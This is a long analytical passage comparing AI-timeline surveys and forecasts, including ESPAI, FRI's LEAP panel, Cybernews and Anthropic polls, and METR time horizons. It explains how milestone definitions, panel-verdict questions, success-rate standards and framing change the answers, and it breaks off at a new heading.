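Other surveys and forecasts use different milestones, some under the same names. Müller and Bostrom used their own version of high-level machine intelligence when they surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, and in October the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about it (results in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher".

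| Source and milestone | Work the AI has to do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
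| Cybernews, AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for | At least as good as a well-trained person |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | AI research | A company would prefer an all-AI team to the best human researchers without AI |

Müller and Bostrom's milestone is much easier to reach than either of the ESPAI's, because "most" professions leaves out the hardest ones and a "typical" human is a modest standard. It shares the name HLMI with one of the ESPAI's milestones, which causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues describe the ESPAI's HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's wording, as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A reader would think that both ESPAI groups had been asked about jobs, one about most of them and the other about all, and would miss the contrast between tasks and occupations.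 The same passage presents the 69-year gap as an example of framing effects, although elsewhere in their report they attribute it to definitions.

The two AGI surveys of 2026 got very different answers. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, since Cybernews defined AGI by a wide range of tasks and the institute by every non-physical occupation. But the surveys also had different respondents and answer formats, and the institute's question required most panelists to agree that AGI exists.

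The 2050 date is limited evidence that robots explain the ESPAI gap. It fits that explanation because it concerns occupations, leaves out physical work and comes 48 years before the latest FAOL date. However, the forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which excludes the later dates that FAOL respondents could give. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then, so without that condition the 50% point is roughly where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. The two surveys also drew on different experts, more than a year apart.

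Older surveys have the same problem. At AI@50, a 2006 conference that marked 50 years of AI research, the organisers asked how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, published in 2011, gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results may not mean that experts rapidly changed their minds. The 2006 question offered "never" as a choice, while the later one asked for the years at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The 2006 audience was also unusual because it included all the surviving participants of the field's founding conference in 1956, as well as graduate students funded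 by the American military's research agency.

Forecasts for a single occupation vary just as much. Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no one deliberately slows AI development substantially. ESPAI respondents in 2023 expected the same occupation to be automated after 2047. Lifland and colleagues had three more years of evidence, and they follow AI progress closely. They also had a different threshold in mind, since a company might prefer a tireless AI team to human researchers before machines were better and cheaper at every part of the job.

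When two surveys differ in wording, respondents and year, it's impossible to tell how much each contributes to the difference between their dates. One way to avoid this problem is to compare years while keeping the wording and recruitment method fixed, as with the HLMI dates of 2023 and 2024. Another is to check whether meeting one definition logically implies meeting the other. Anything that satisfies FAOL also satisfies Müller and Bostrom's definition, so no consistent person can expect FAOL first. Neither FAOL nor the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI implies the other, because FAOL includes physical work while the institute sets a higher standard for the rest, so a consistent expert could expect either first.

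## One's own view, colleagues' views or a panel's verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue for five years about whether it has arrived should therefore answer 2050.

Surveys can ask about the same milestone from three perspectives. For example, an expert might put the chance that an AI agent will be able to run a small company by 2030 at 40%, guess that the typical colleague would say 20%, and predict that 30% of a panel will say in 2030 that such an agent exists. These answers are compatible because the first is a forecast about agents, the second is a guess about colleagues' current views, and the third depends on both what agents can do by 2030 and how the panelists judge it.

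The guess about colleagues and the prediction about the panel are both meta-predictions. A survey team can check the guess once the colleagues have answered the same survey, but must wait until 2030 to check the prediction.

### Guessing what others believe

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents answered in the fixed-years format and others in the fixed-probabilities format. The median answers were:

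| Question | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year in which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year in which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Respondents also guessed what people would answer, and both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians. But in the fixed-probabilities format, which asks for years, each group estimated its own members' timeline accurately. So a researcher may judge colleagues' opinions well when stating them as years and badly when stating them as probabilities.

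For the respondents' own forecasts, however, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the year when the probability reached 50% (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 respondents, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, so the format effect doesn't seem to occur for every milestone.

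Only 582 of the invited researchers (6.2%) took part. A guess about colleagues' views that is wrong for these respondents could still be right for AI researchers in general, if nonrespondents expect AI to have subjective experience sooner than respondents do. The survey can therefore show that people misjudge the respondents' views, but not how well they know the views of the whole field.

### Why LEAP asks for a panel's verdict

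FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and sends the panel's members five or six forecasting questions about once a month. The first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* how they looked for prominent experts of the kind policymakers would consult. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, including time spent writing down reasons.

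Unlike surveys such as the ESPAI, LEAP also offers prizes for accuracy. To award them, the team must compare each forecast with an outcome. For many questions it can use published figures, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips made by self-driving cars. But no statistic measures the general level of AI progress, and experts may still disagree about it when the forecast date arrives.

The team has handled such questions in two ways. It asked directly how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, from the video recorder to agriculture. It regards this question as "inherently subjective" and won't score the forecasts, so it offered ten prizes of $200 for the best explanations instead. For the level of AI progress in 2030, it asked experts to forecast how the panel will vote, which FRI can check by counting the votes.

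When a question asks for a panel's verdict, the result depends on who votes. FRI told respondents that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% industry employees and 10% economists, and that it would recruit a panel with this composition if the existing one changed much. According to Murphy and colleagues, the experts who answered the first three surveys were 22% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 22% industry employees and 20% economists. This may not matter much, since the four groups gave similar forecasts. Their forecasts differed significantly in 7.8% of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

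### The question about 2030

The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The scenarios take up more than two pages and include these abilities:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
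| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional human help | Load it as fast as most people, without help | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

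The instructions told respondents to consider what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is typically at least as reliable.

The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving about 49% for moderate progress. FRI presented these figures as probabilities when it released the report on 10 November 2025, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, FRI left out "most closely" and gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself.

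Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised the question on the same forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard raised three problems: FRI had reported a share of votes as a probability, it had treated the best-matching scenario as something that would happen, and the slowest scenario already assumed a lot of progress.

### A share of votes is not a probability

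A candidate's predicted share of the vote, such as 55%, is different from the candidate's chance of winning. Bouchard makes this comparison, and also imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. An eruption is hard to miss, so the percentage will be close to 0 or 100, however likely an eruption is.

Suppose that rapid AI progress would be just as obvious, and that someone gives it a 51% chance. Then there is a 51% chance that every panelist chooses "rapid" and a 49% chance that nobody does. The expected share is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. If the person's probability falls to 49%, the expected share falls by only two points, while the most likely share falls from 100% to 0%.

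LEAP's scoring rule favours the expected share, because it penalises the square of the error. For someone with a 51% belief, the average penalty for answering *x* is

0.51 × (100 − *x*)² + 0.49 × *x*²

The expected penalty is 2,499 for an answer of 51, the lowest for any answer, and 4,900 for an answer of 100. If the penalty were the error itself instead of its square, 100 would be the best answer. So if experts expect a unanimous panel and answer to minimise their expected penalty, their shares equal their probabilities and FRI's original description is correct.

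But a unanimous panel is unlikely. Panelists disagreed even about the present, since some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Suppose an expert is sure that the vote in 2030 will be 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. This expert gives the same answers as the average respondent but sees almost no chance that "rapid" will win. Even if each of 339 panelists chose independently with those probabilities, "moderate" would beat "rapid" by about 26 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.

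An expected share of 23% is also compatible with a high chance of winning. In a three-way contest, a scenario can win with just over a third of the votes. If someone thinks "rapid" has a 69% chance of winning with about a third of the votes and otherwise gets none, its expected share is again 23%. So the published figure is consistent with any chance of winning from almost zero to almost 70%.

To work out what an expert believes about AI itself, one also has to know how the expert thinks panelists would vote if progress were rapid and if it weren't. Let *r* be the percentage who would correctly choose "rapid", *s* the percentage who would wrongly choose it, and *E* the expected share. The expert's own probability of rapid progress is then

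*p* = (*E* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

With an expected share of 23%, the result varies widely:

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose "rapid" if it isn't | Expert's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal starts from the expert's own probability instead. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who choose "rapid", rather than probabilities, the expected share is also 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. Someone with the same beliefs could therefore answer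 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how they read the question.

Some respondents did misread the question. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, cited the result in an argument with Bouchard and later admitted that he had mistaken the figure for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The report was also inconsistent, since a footnote said that FRI had asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal argues that if FRI could confuse these questions in its own report, many respondents probably did too.

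Experts who misread the question as asking for the most likely share, and who expected a unanimous panel, would have answered 0% or 100%. Most experts did not do this, since the middle half of the answers for "rapid" lay between 10% and 30%. Those answers could be expected shares, forecasts of a divided vote or plain probabilities, and nobody can tell how many experts meant each.

The question had yet another meaning for members of the public, who were forecasting how experts would vote. They gave "rapid" an average of 26%, slightly more than the experts did, although they expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts that the team compared. They may have given the higher figure because they think experts are easily impressed, not because they expect faster progress.

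### The best match and the slowest scenario

A scenario can be the best match without coming true. If AI stagnates, "slow" is still the closest of the three, so the 28% for "slow" includes futures in which AI never reaches most of the abilities on that list. Similarly, someone might see a 10% chance that everything in the rapid scenario happens, and a further 13% chance of a future that falls short of it but is closer to it than to the moderate one. That person would give "rapid" a 23% chance of being the best match. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, accepted this criticism at once and promised to restore the qualification.

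Bouchard argued that the slowest scenario describes AI at or near AGI, so respondents who read it may come to think of large advances as the minimum. As evidence that the scenario assumes too much, Bouchard noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Murphy disagreed that the scenario was badly chosen. He replied that other people thought it was barely an improvement on existing AI, and that adding scenarios would make a long question longer. He added that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes.

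The slow scenario's standard for software now looks less demanding than it did in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported in May 2026 that an AI model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours. Doing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs is no longer a remote prospect, though real jobs are messier than test tasks. The scenario's household robots may still be too optimistic for a minimum level of progress.

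Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued that the results showed no sign of a problem. Respondents who thought progress would fall short of even the slow scenario should have expected nearly everyone to choose "slow", yet the average answer was 28%. This is evidence that most respondents expected more progress than the slow scenario describes. It doesn't show what they would have expected if they hadn't read the scenarios, which is the point of Bouchard's objection.

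A split ballot could settle this by giving half of the respondents a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. A panelist who finds "moderate" a better match than "slow" has no reason to switch to an even slower scenario, so the new one should take votes only from "slow". If the expected shares for "moderate" and "rapid" also fell, the original choice of scenarios must have raised them.

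### FRI's defence and the correction

By 2 December 2025, FRI had changed the wording in both the report and the forum announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The numbers are the same, but FRI no longer presents them as the chance of an event.

FRI still defends the question. Murphy and his co-author Ezra Karger wanted forecasts that they could later score, and they trust a group's judgement more than an individual's. Karger gives the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is worthless, but his forecast of how his colleagues will vote may be useful, and FRI can reward him for getting it right. titotal objects that a single answer mixes Bob's view of AI with his view of the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who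 thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks panelists choose at random.

Asking researchers about their colleagues may also reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, as a reader of titotal's post pointed out. A researcher who would be embarrassed to predict rapid progress may be willing to say that colleagues expect it. This helps only if researchers judge their colleagues' views well, and Dreksler and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes don't.

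As a remedy, titotal suggests asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario, the probability that it will get the most votes, and the percentage of panelists who would agree with them if it came true. FRI could score the forecasts about the panel, and the question about respondents' own views would give most readers the number they want.

Karger also said that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, since it concerns only one of the 18 questions. But only a few of the 18 deal with AI progress in general, and FRI's announcement cited this question twice.

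Two other LEAP questions also ask for percentages of panelists. One asks what percentage will agree in 2030 that weaknesses such as hallucination and shallow reasoning are serious limitations of AI, and the other asks the same about obstacles to adoption, such as cost. This format is less confusing because panelists can agree with several items and no item has to win, so readers are less likely to mistake the percentage for the chance of an event.

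### The 2026 question about AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked LEAP members for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, assuming it does. Unlike the 23% for rapid progress, the answer is a probability, because the question has a yes-or-no outcome.

The superforecasters' medians, 80% and 2047, were close to the experts' 80% and 2050. Someone who quotes only "AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century. To include it, one can multiply the chances for each year by 0.8:

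| Year | Chance that a majority agrees by then, if it does so before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance in 2050 is therefore 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians as if they were one person's answers. Experts who gave less than 80% may also have named later years.

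The median year can also hide a change of opinion. Suppose a later survey finds that the probability of agreement before 2100 has dropped from 80% to 40%, but experts' estimates of when it would happen, if it does, are unchanged. The median year would still be 2050, although the chance of agreement by then would have halved to 20%.

Even the complete answer is a forecast of the panel's verdict. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, but sees a 10% chance that most panelists would deny it even if it did, should answer 81%. Panelists might also agree too early, if a company's claims convince them before the system has demonstrated its abilities. The answers would then give a date before AGI arrives instead of after.

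There is less reason to ask experts to predict a panel's verdict on AGI than on progress by 2030. An expert who names 2065 would wait almost 40 years for a prize, so the promise of a score gives them little incentive to be accurate. FRI could also ask experts when they think AGI will exist, whatever the panel says. The gap between the two dates would show how long they expect the debate over whether AGI exists to last.

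## What agents can do now, soon or by a given date

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. A definition would have helped, but two people who agree on what the work is can still mean different things by "AI can do it", because one is thinking of a product on sale and the other of something a laboratory could build.

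### Four claims behind "AI can do it"

Consider an invented agent that handles repairs for a landlord. It reads a tenant's message, decides which tradesperson to call, collects quotes, books a visit and checks that the repair worked. Someone who says that AI can do this could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A released agent does it today | The landlord can buy an agent that works | Try it on real requests |
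| Today's model would do it with better scaffolding | A few months of work on the agent's tools, memory and instructions would be enough | Do that work, then test the agent |
| A well-funded lab could build a system for it within a year | The lab could succeed if it tried, even if it had to train a new model | Build the system |
| Such a system will exist by the end of 2030 | Somebody actually builds one | Wait |

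Suppose the landlord buys the best agent available, and it does everything except chase plumbers who don't reply. Then no released agent does the whole task. If it fails only because nothing prompts it to act three days later, a calendar and a list of open requests might solve the problem, so today's model could do the task with better scaffolding (the software around the model). If it also misjudges photographs of leaks, better scaffolding probably won't help much, but a lab might be able to train a better model within a year. Whether anyone does so by 2030 depends partly on what landlords will pay.

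A respondent might put the chance that AI can manage repairs at 5% for a released agent, 40% with better scaffolding, 80% for a lab that tries, and 70% for a system that exists by the end of 2030. To be consistent, each of the first three numbers must be at least as high as the one before it, since a lab could buy the released agent or improve its scaffolding if that were enough. The forecast for 2030 can be lower than 80%, because labs may prefer to work on something else, or higher, because four years allow more research than one. If a newspaper reports only that the respondent thinks AI "can" manage repairs, readers won't know whether the respondent's estimate was 5% or 80%.

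Only the claim about released agents can be tested immediately. If a team spends three months building scaffolding for a model and the resulting agent fails, a better team might have succeeded. Experts can therefore watch the same agent fail and still disagree about what its model could do.

Scaffolding can make a large difference to how well an agent performs. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. According to AGI Society, it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. An expert who had seen only the lower score could reasonably have said that Astra fails much of the test, which would have been wrong for Astra with the adapter. This is one test, and better software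 may help much less with failures that lost reasoning doesn't cause.

Claims about what a lab could build also depend on how much it may spend. An expert who imagines two engineers and one who imagines two thousand may give different answers even if they agree about the technology. When the OECD asked experts to rate AI on tests designed for people, it therefore specified a budget and a development time. The ESPAI's definition of "feasible" includes a one-year time limit but no budget.

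### How often and how well

Asking what an agent "can" do also leaves the required success rate unspecified. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, METR put the horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80%. So the answer to "Can it do a day's work for a programmer?" is yes if 50% success is enough and no if 80% is required.

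METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer, along a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Taking 16 hours and 3 hours as exact, the curve implies:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The figures for 90% and 99% are extrapolations, and I wouldn't put much weight on them individually.

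A respondent's unstated standard for reliability can change the answer considerably. A landlord who would accept an agent that gets one repair in five wrong would say it can handle much longer jobs than a landlord who would accept only one error in a hundred.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. An agent that gets 60% of a landlord's repairs right might have a 60% chance of success on any repair, or it might always succeed with plumbing and electrics and always fail with roofs. In the first case, the landlord can try again, provided somebody notices the failure. In the second, trying again is useless, but the landlord can send roof repairs to a person.

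How well the agent must do the work matters too. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on 12,078 examples of tasks from their own occupations. The workers scored each output from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would judge it. A 7 meant that it met the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Of the outputs, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The same grades therefore support "AI can do most of these tasks" if the standard is a 7, and "AI can do about a quarter of them" if it is a 9.

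The researchers used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to select tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and they left out purely physical tasks, so the selection doesn't represent all work. They also graded written output rather than agents acting over many steps, so a model could do well on these tasks and still be unable to manage a repair from the tenant's message to the plumber's visit.

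Success depended much less on task length than in METR's tests. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted for outputs scoring at least 7 is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

This gives about 63% for one-hour tasks and 57% for eight-hour tasks, compared with 91% and 64% on the METR curve for Mythos Preview. Pooling 41 models may explain some of the difference, since averaging steep curves that drop at different task lengths produces a flatter one. But the curve stayed nearly as flat when the researchers looked separately at large models or at recent ones. Inconsistent grading could also flatten it, whereas most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check.

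A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. The 50% horizon is about 100 hours of work, and the 80% horizon is under three seconds. The 80% figure is far outside the range of the data and describes no real task. It means only that the models, taken together, didn't reach 80% success at any task length, so the answer to a question that requires 80% success would be "no" for short tasks as well as long ones.

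The study also shows how fast a statement about what agents can do now goes out of date. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, a 70% success rate would have risen to about 77% a year later, shortly after the paper came out in July 2026.

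### What people say AI can do now

Saying what AI can do today requires no prediction, but people's answers still depend on how they interpret the question. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, and 75% said that AI was as good as or better than humans at research, the highest share on the list. The lowest was 44%, for service and support. When another Anthropic survey asked American adults about a specific kind of research in August 2026, only about a quarter thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

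AI improved between the two surveys, so the share should have risen if the questions had meant the same thing, but it fell to a third of its earlier level. The likely reason is that "research" includes looking up which washing machine to buy, and "humans" is a lower standard than "a qualified professional". This would be a difference in meaning rather than a framing effect. The surveys also had different samples, which could account for some of the gap.

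The Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists, has the same problem. Its definition covers "a wide range" of intellectual tasks but specifies no success rate or cost, and an unreleased system could satisfy it. One researcher may have said yes because a model writes good code and good essays, while another said no because it needs supervision for both. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the result as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI is.

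The 22.3% figure is also imprecise, because it represents only 23 of the 103 people Cybernews questioned online between 1 and 9 October. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be from about 15% to 31%. The poll was open to people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which is a looser requirement than the ESPAI's. Those who care most about AGI may also have been the most likely to take part.

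Other answers in the poll make the 22.3% harder to interpret. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI exists or will within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Any who said AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough contradicted themselves, unless they meant the breakthrough has happened. Slightly more respondents than the 22.3% thought that AI can already speed up its own development with little human help (26.2%), and 5.9% thought that AI far better than the best human experts exists.

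### Judging AI's help and measuring it

In Anthropic's August survey, 59% of the company's staff said that a task suited to AI, such as summarising a document, takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI's help. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said the same.

Experts' impressions of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

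The programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect, even though they had just done the work. The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on projects where the programmers already knew what to do, so the result may not apply to someone summarising an unfamiliar document. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI now helps more than it did in early 2025, but the missing tasks make the size of the improvement hard to measure.

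AI can slow people down on tasks it is able to do. Someone who waits ten minutes for an agent and then spends an hour checking its correct answer may lose time even though the agent succeeded. The answer to "Does AI make you faster?" can therefore differ from the answer to "Can AI do this task?"

Mertens and colleagues' graders had an easier job than the programmers, who had to estimate how long they would have taken without help, because the graders judged finished work. Their grades are still opinions, and a grader can miss an error that would show up when somebody used the document. What a hypothetical manager would accept may also differ from what a real one would.

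### Staff and the public on 2030

Anthropic's survey compares what its staff and American adults think AI can do now and will be able to do later. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, from every department. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it.

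| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| It will be able to by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will never be able to do the task (range over the eight tasks) | 19% to 40% | At most 2% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could handle by 2030 | 28% | 75% |

The two groups nearly agree about what AI can do today but disagree about next year. TecnoAndroid argues that if staff were more optimistic only because they have access to better models, they should also rate current AI more highly. That is reasonable, but two differences between the groups could cancel out. Staff often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes, so some of them may count systems the public has never seen, which would raise their ratings. They may also have a stricter idea of what it takes to publish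 a study, which would lower them. A question that named a released model and gave an example of an acceptable study would remove both possibilities.

"By 2027" can mean by the start of 2027 or by its end. In August 2026, the start was less than five months away and the end almost 17. The difference hardly matters for a respondent who expects slow progress, but one who expects the change within a year could answer no for the start of 2027 and yes for the end.

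The kind of work people do doesn't explain most of the gap in expectations about their own jobs. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to handle 33% of their working hours by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Restricting the comparison to those users reduces the 47-point gap with Anthropic's staff to 35 points. The remaining gap may reflect experience with AI agents, the views of people who choose to work at an AI company, or the company's interest in high expectations, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

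Staff also gave a median answer of 95% when asked how much of the work of developing a new AI model AI could do by the end of 2030. For their own jobs, the mean answer was 75%. This doesn't show that they think AI research is easier to automate than their own jobs, because a median and a mean can differ even when the answers are identical. For example, if five people answer 35%, 50%, 95%, 95% and 100%, their median is 95% and their mean is 75%.

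Mertens and colleagues extrapolate a trend in which models complete 88% to 97% of the tasks in their study to a minimum standard by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound because progress may slow. The American workers' 28% is much lower, but both figures can be right because the workers' figure is a share of all working hours, not of the study's tasks. If tasks of that kind fill 30% of a typical worker's hours and AI can do 93% of them, it can handle about 28% of the hours.

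These comparisons are between groups of people, not wordings, so none of them measures a framing effect. The size of the gaps also depends on the answer format, because the public could answer "don't know", while staff could skip questions but had no such option. Park reports that 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Anthropic excluded these answers. If they were counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the share of the public expecting one would fall from 39% to between 31% and 34%.

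Opinions can also change quickly when the wording stays the same. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the rise. GPT-6 Astra came out between the two surveys, along with the claims that AGI had arrived, but other news may have contributed.

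When a question named a single future year, half of the American adults were asked about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff were asked about 2030. The survey therefore can't show how staff would have answered about an earlier year.

A split ballot among AI researchers could measure how the time reference affects their answers. The survey team would describe the landlord's agent, fix the success rate at 90%, and randomly give each researcher one of the four claims. Better scaffolding can't make the task harder, so if researchers gave a lower probability for an agent with better scaffolding than for a released agent, by more than chance would explain, the wording must have misled some of them. The team could also test two wordings of the same deadline, such as "by 31 December 2027" and "within the next 14 months" in a survey taken on 31 October 2026. Any difference between the answers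 larger than chance would explain would be a framing effect.

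## Examples, reference figures and added clauses

Details added to a question can influence the answers even after the milestone, date and answer format are settled. A survey team might mention how well current AI does on a test, list some examples, or add a clause about how an event would come about.

A number can act as an anchor, meaning that people start from it and adjust too little. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the UN. Shifts towards an anchor are harder to interpret in expert surveys, because the anchor is usually relevant and respondents may have learned something from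 it.

Examples can make some outcomes easier to imagine than others. The list of jobs before the FAOL question may have done this by reminding respondents of work that is hard to automate.

Spelling out the parts of an event can also raise its judged probability, even if the event stays the same. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge a description of an event, not the event itself, and find it more probable when it brings more evidence to mind. If *s*(A) is the support for one description and *s*(B) is the support for the alternative, then

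judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose a survey asks whether a company will withdraw its AI agent from sale next year. For one respondent, withdrawal has a support of 2 and keeping the agent on sale has 8, so the answer is 2/10, or 20%. Another version asks whether the company will withdraw the agent "because of a security failure, a lawsuit, high costs or any other reason". The event is the same, but the respondent now considers each reason separately. If each of the four has a support of 1, the total is 4 and the answer rises to 4/12, or 33%. Listing reasons to keep the agent on sale would lower the answer again.

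### The odds of rare events

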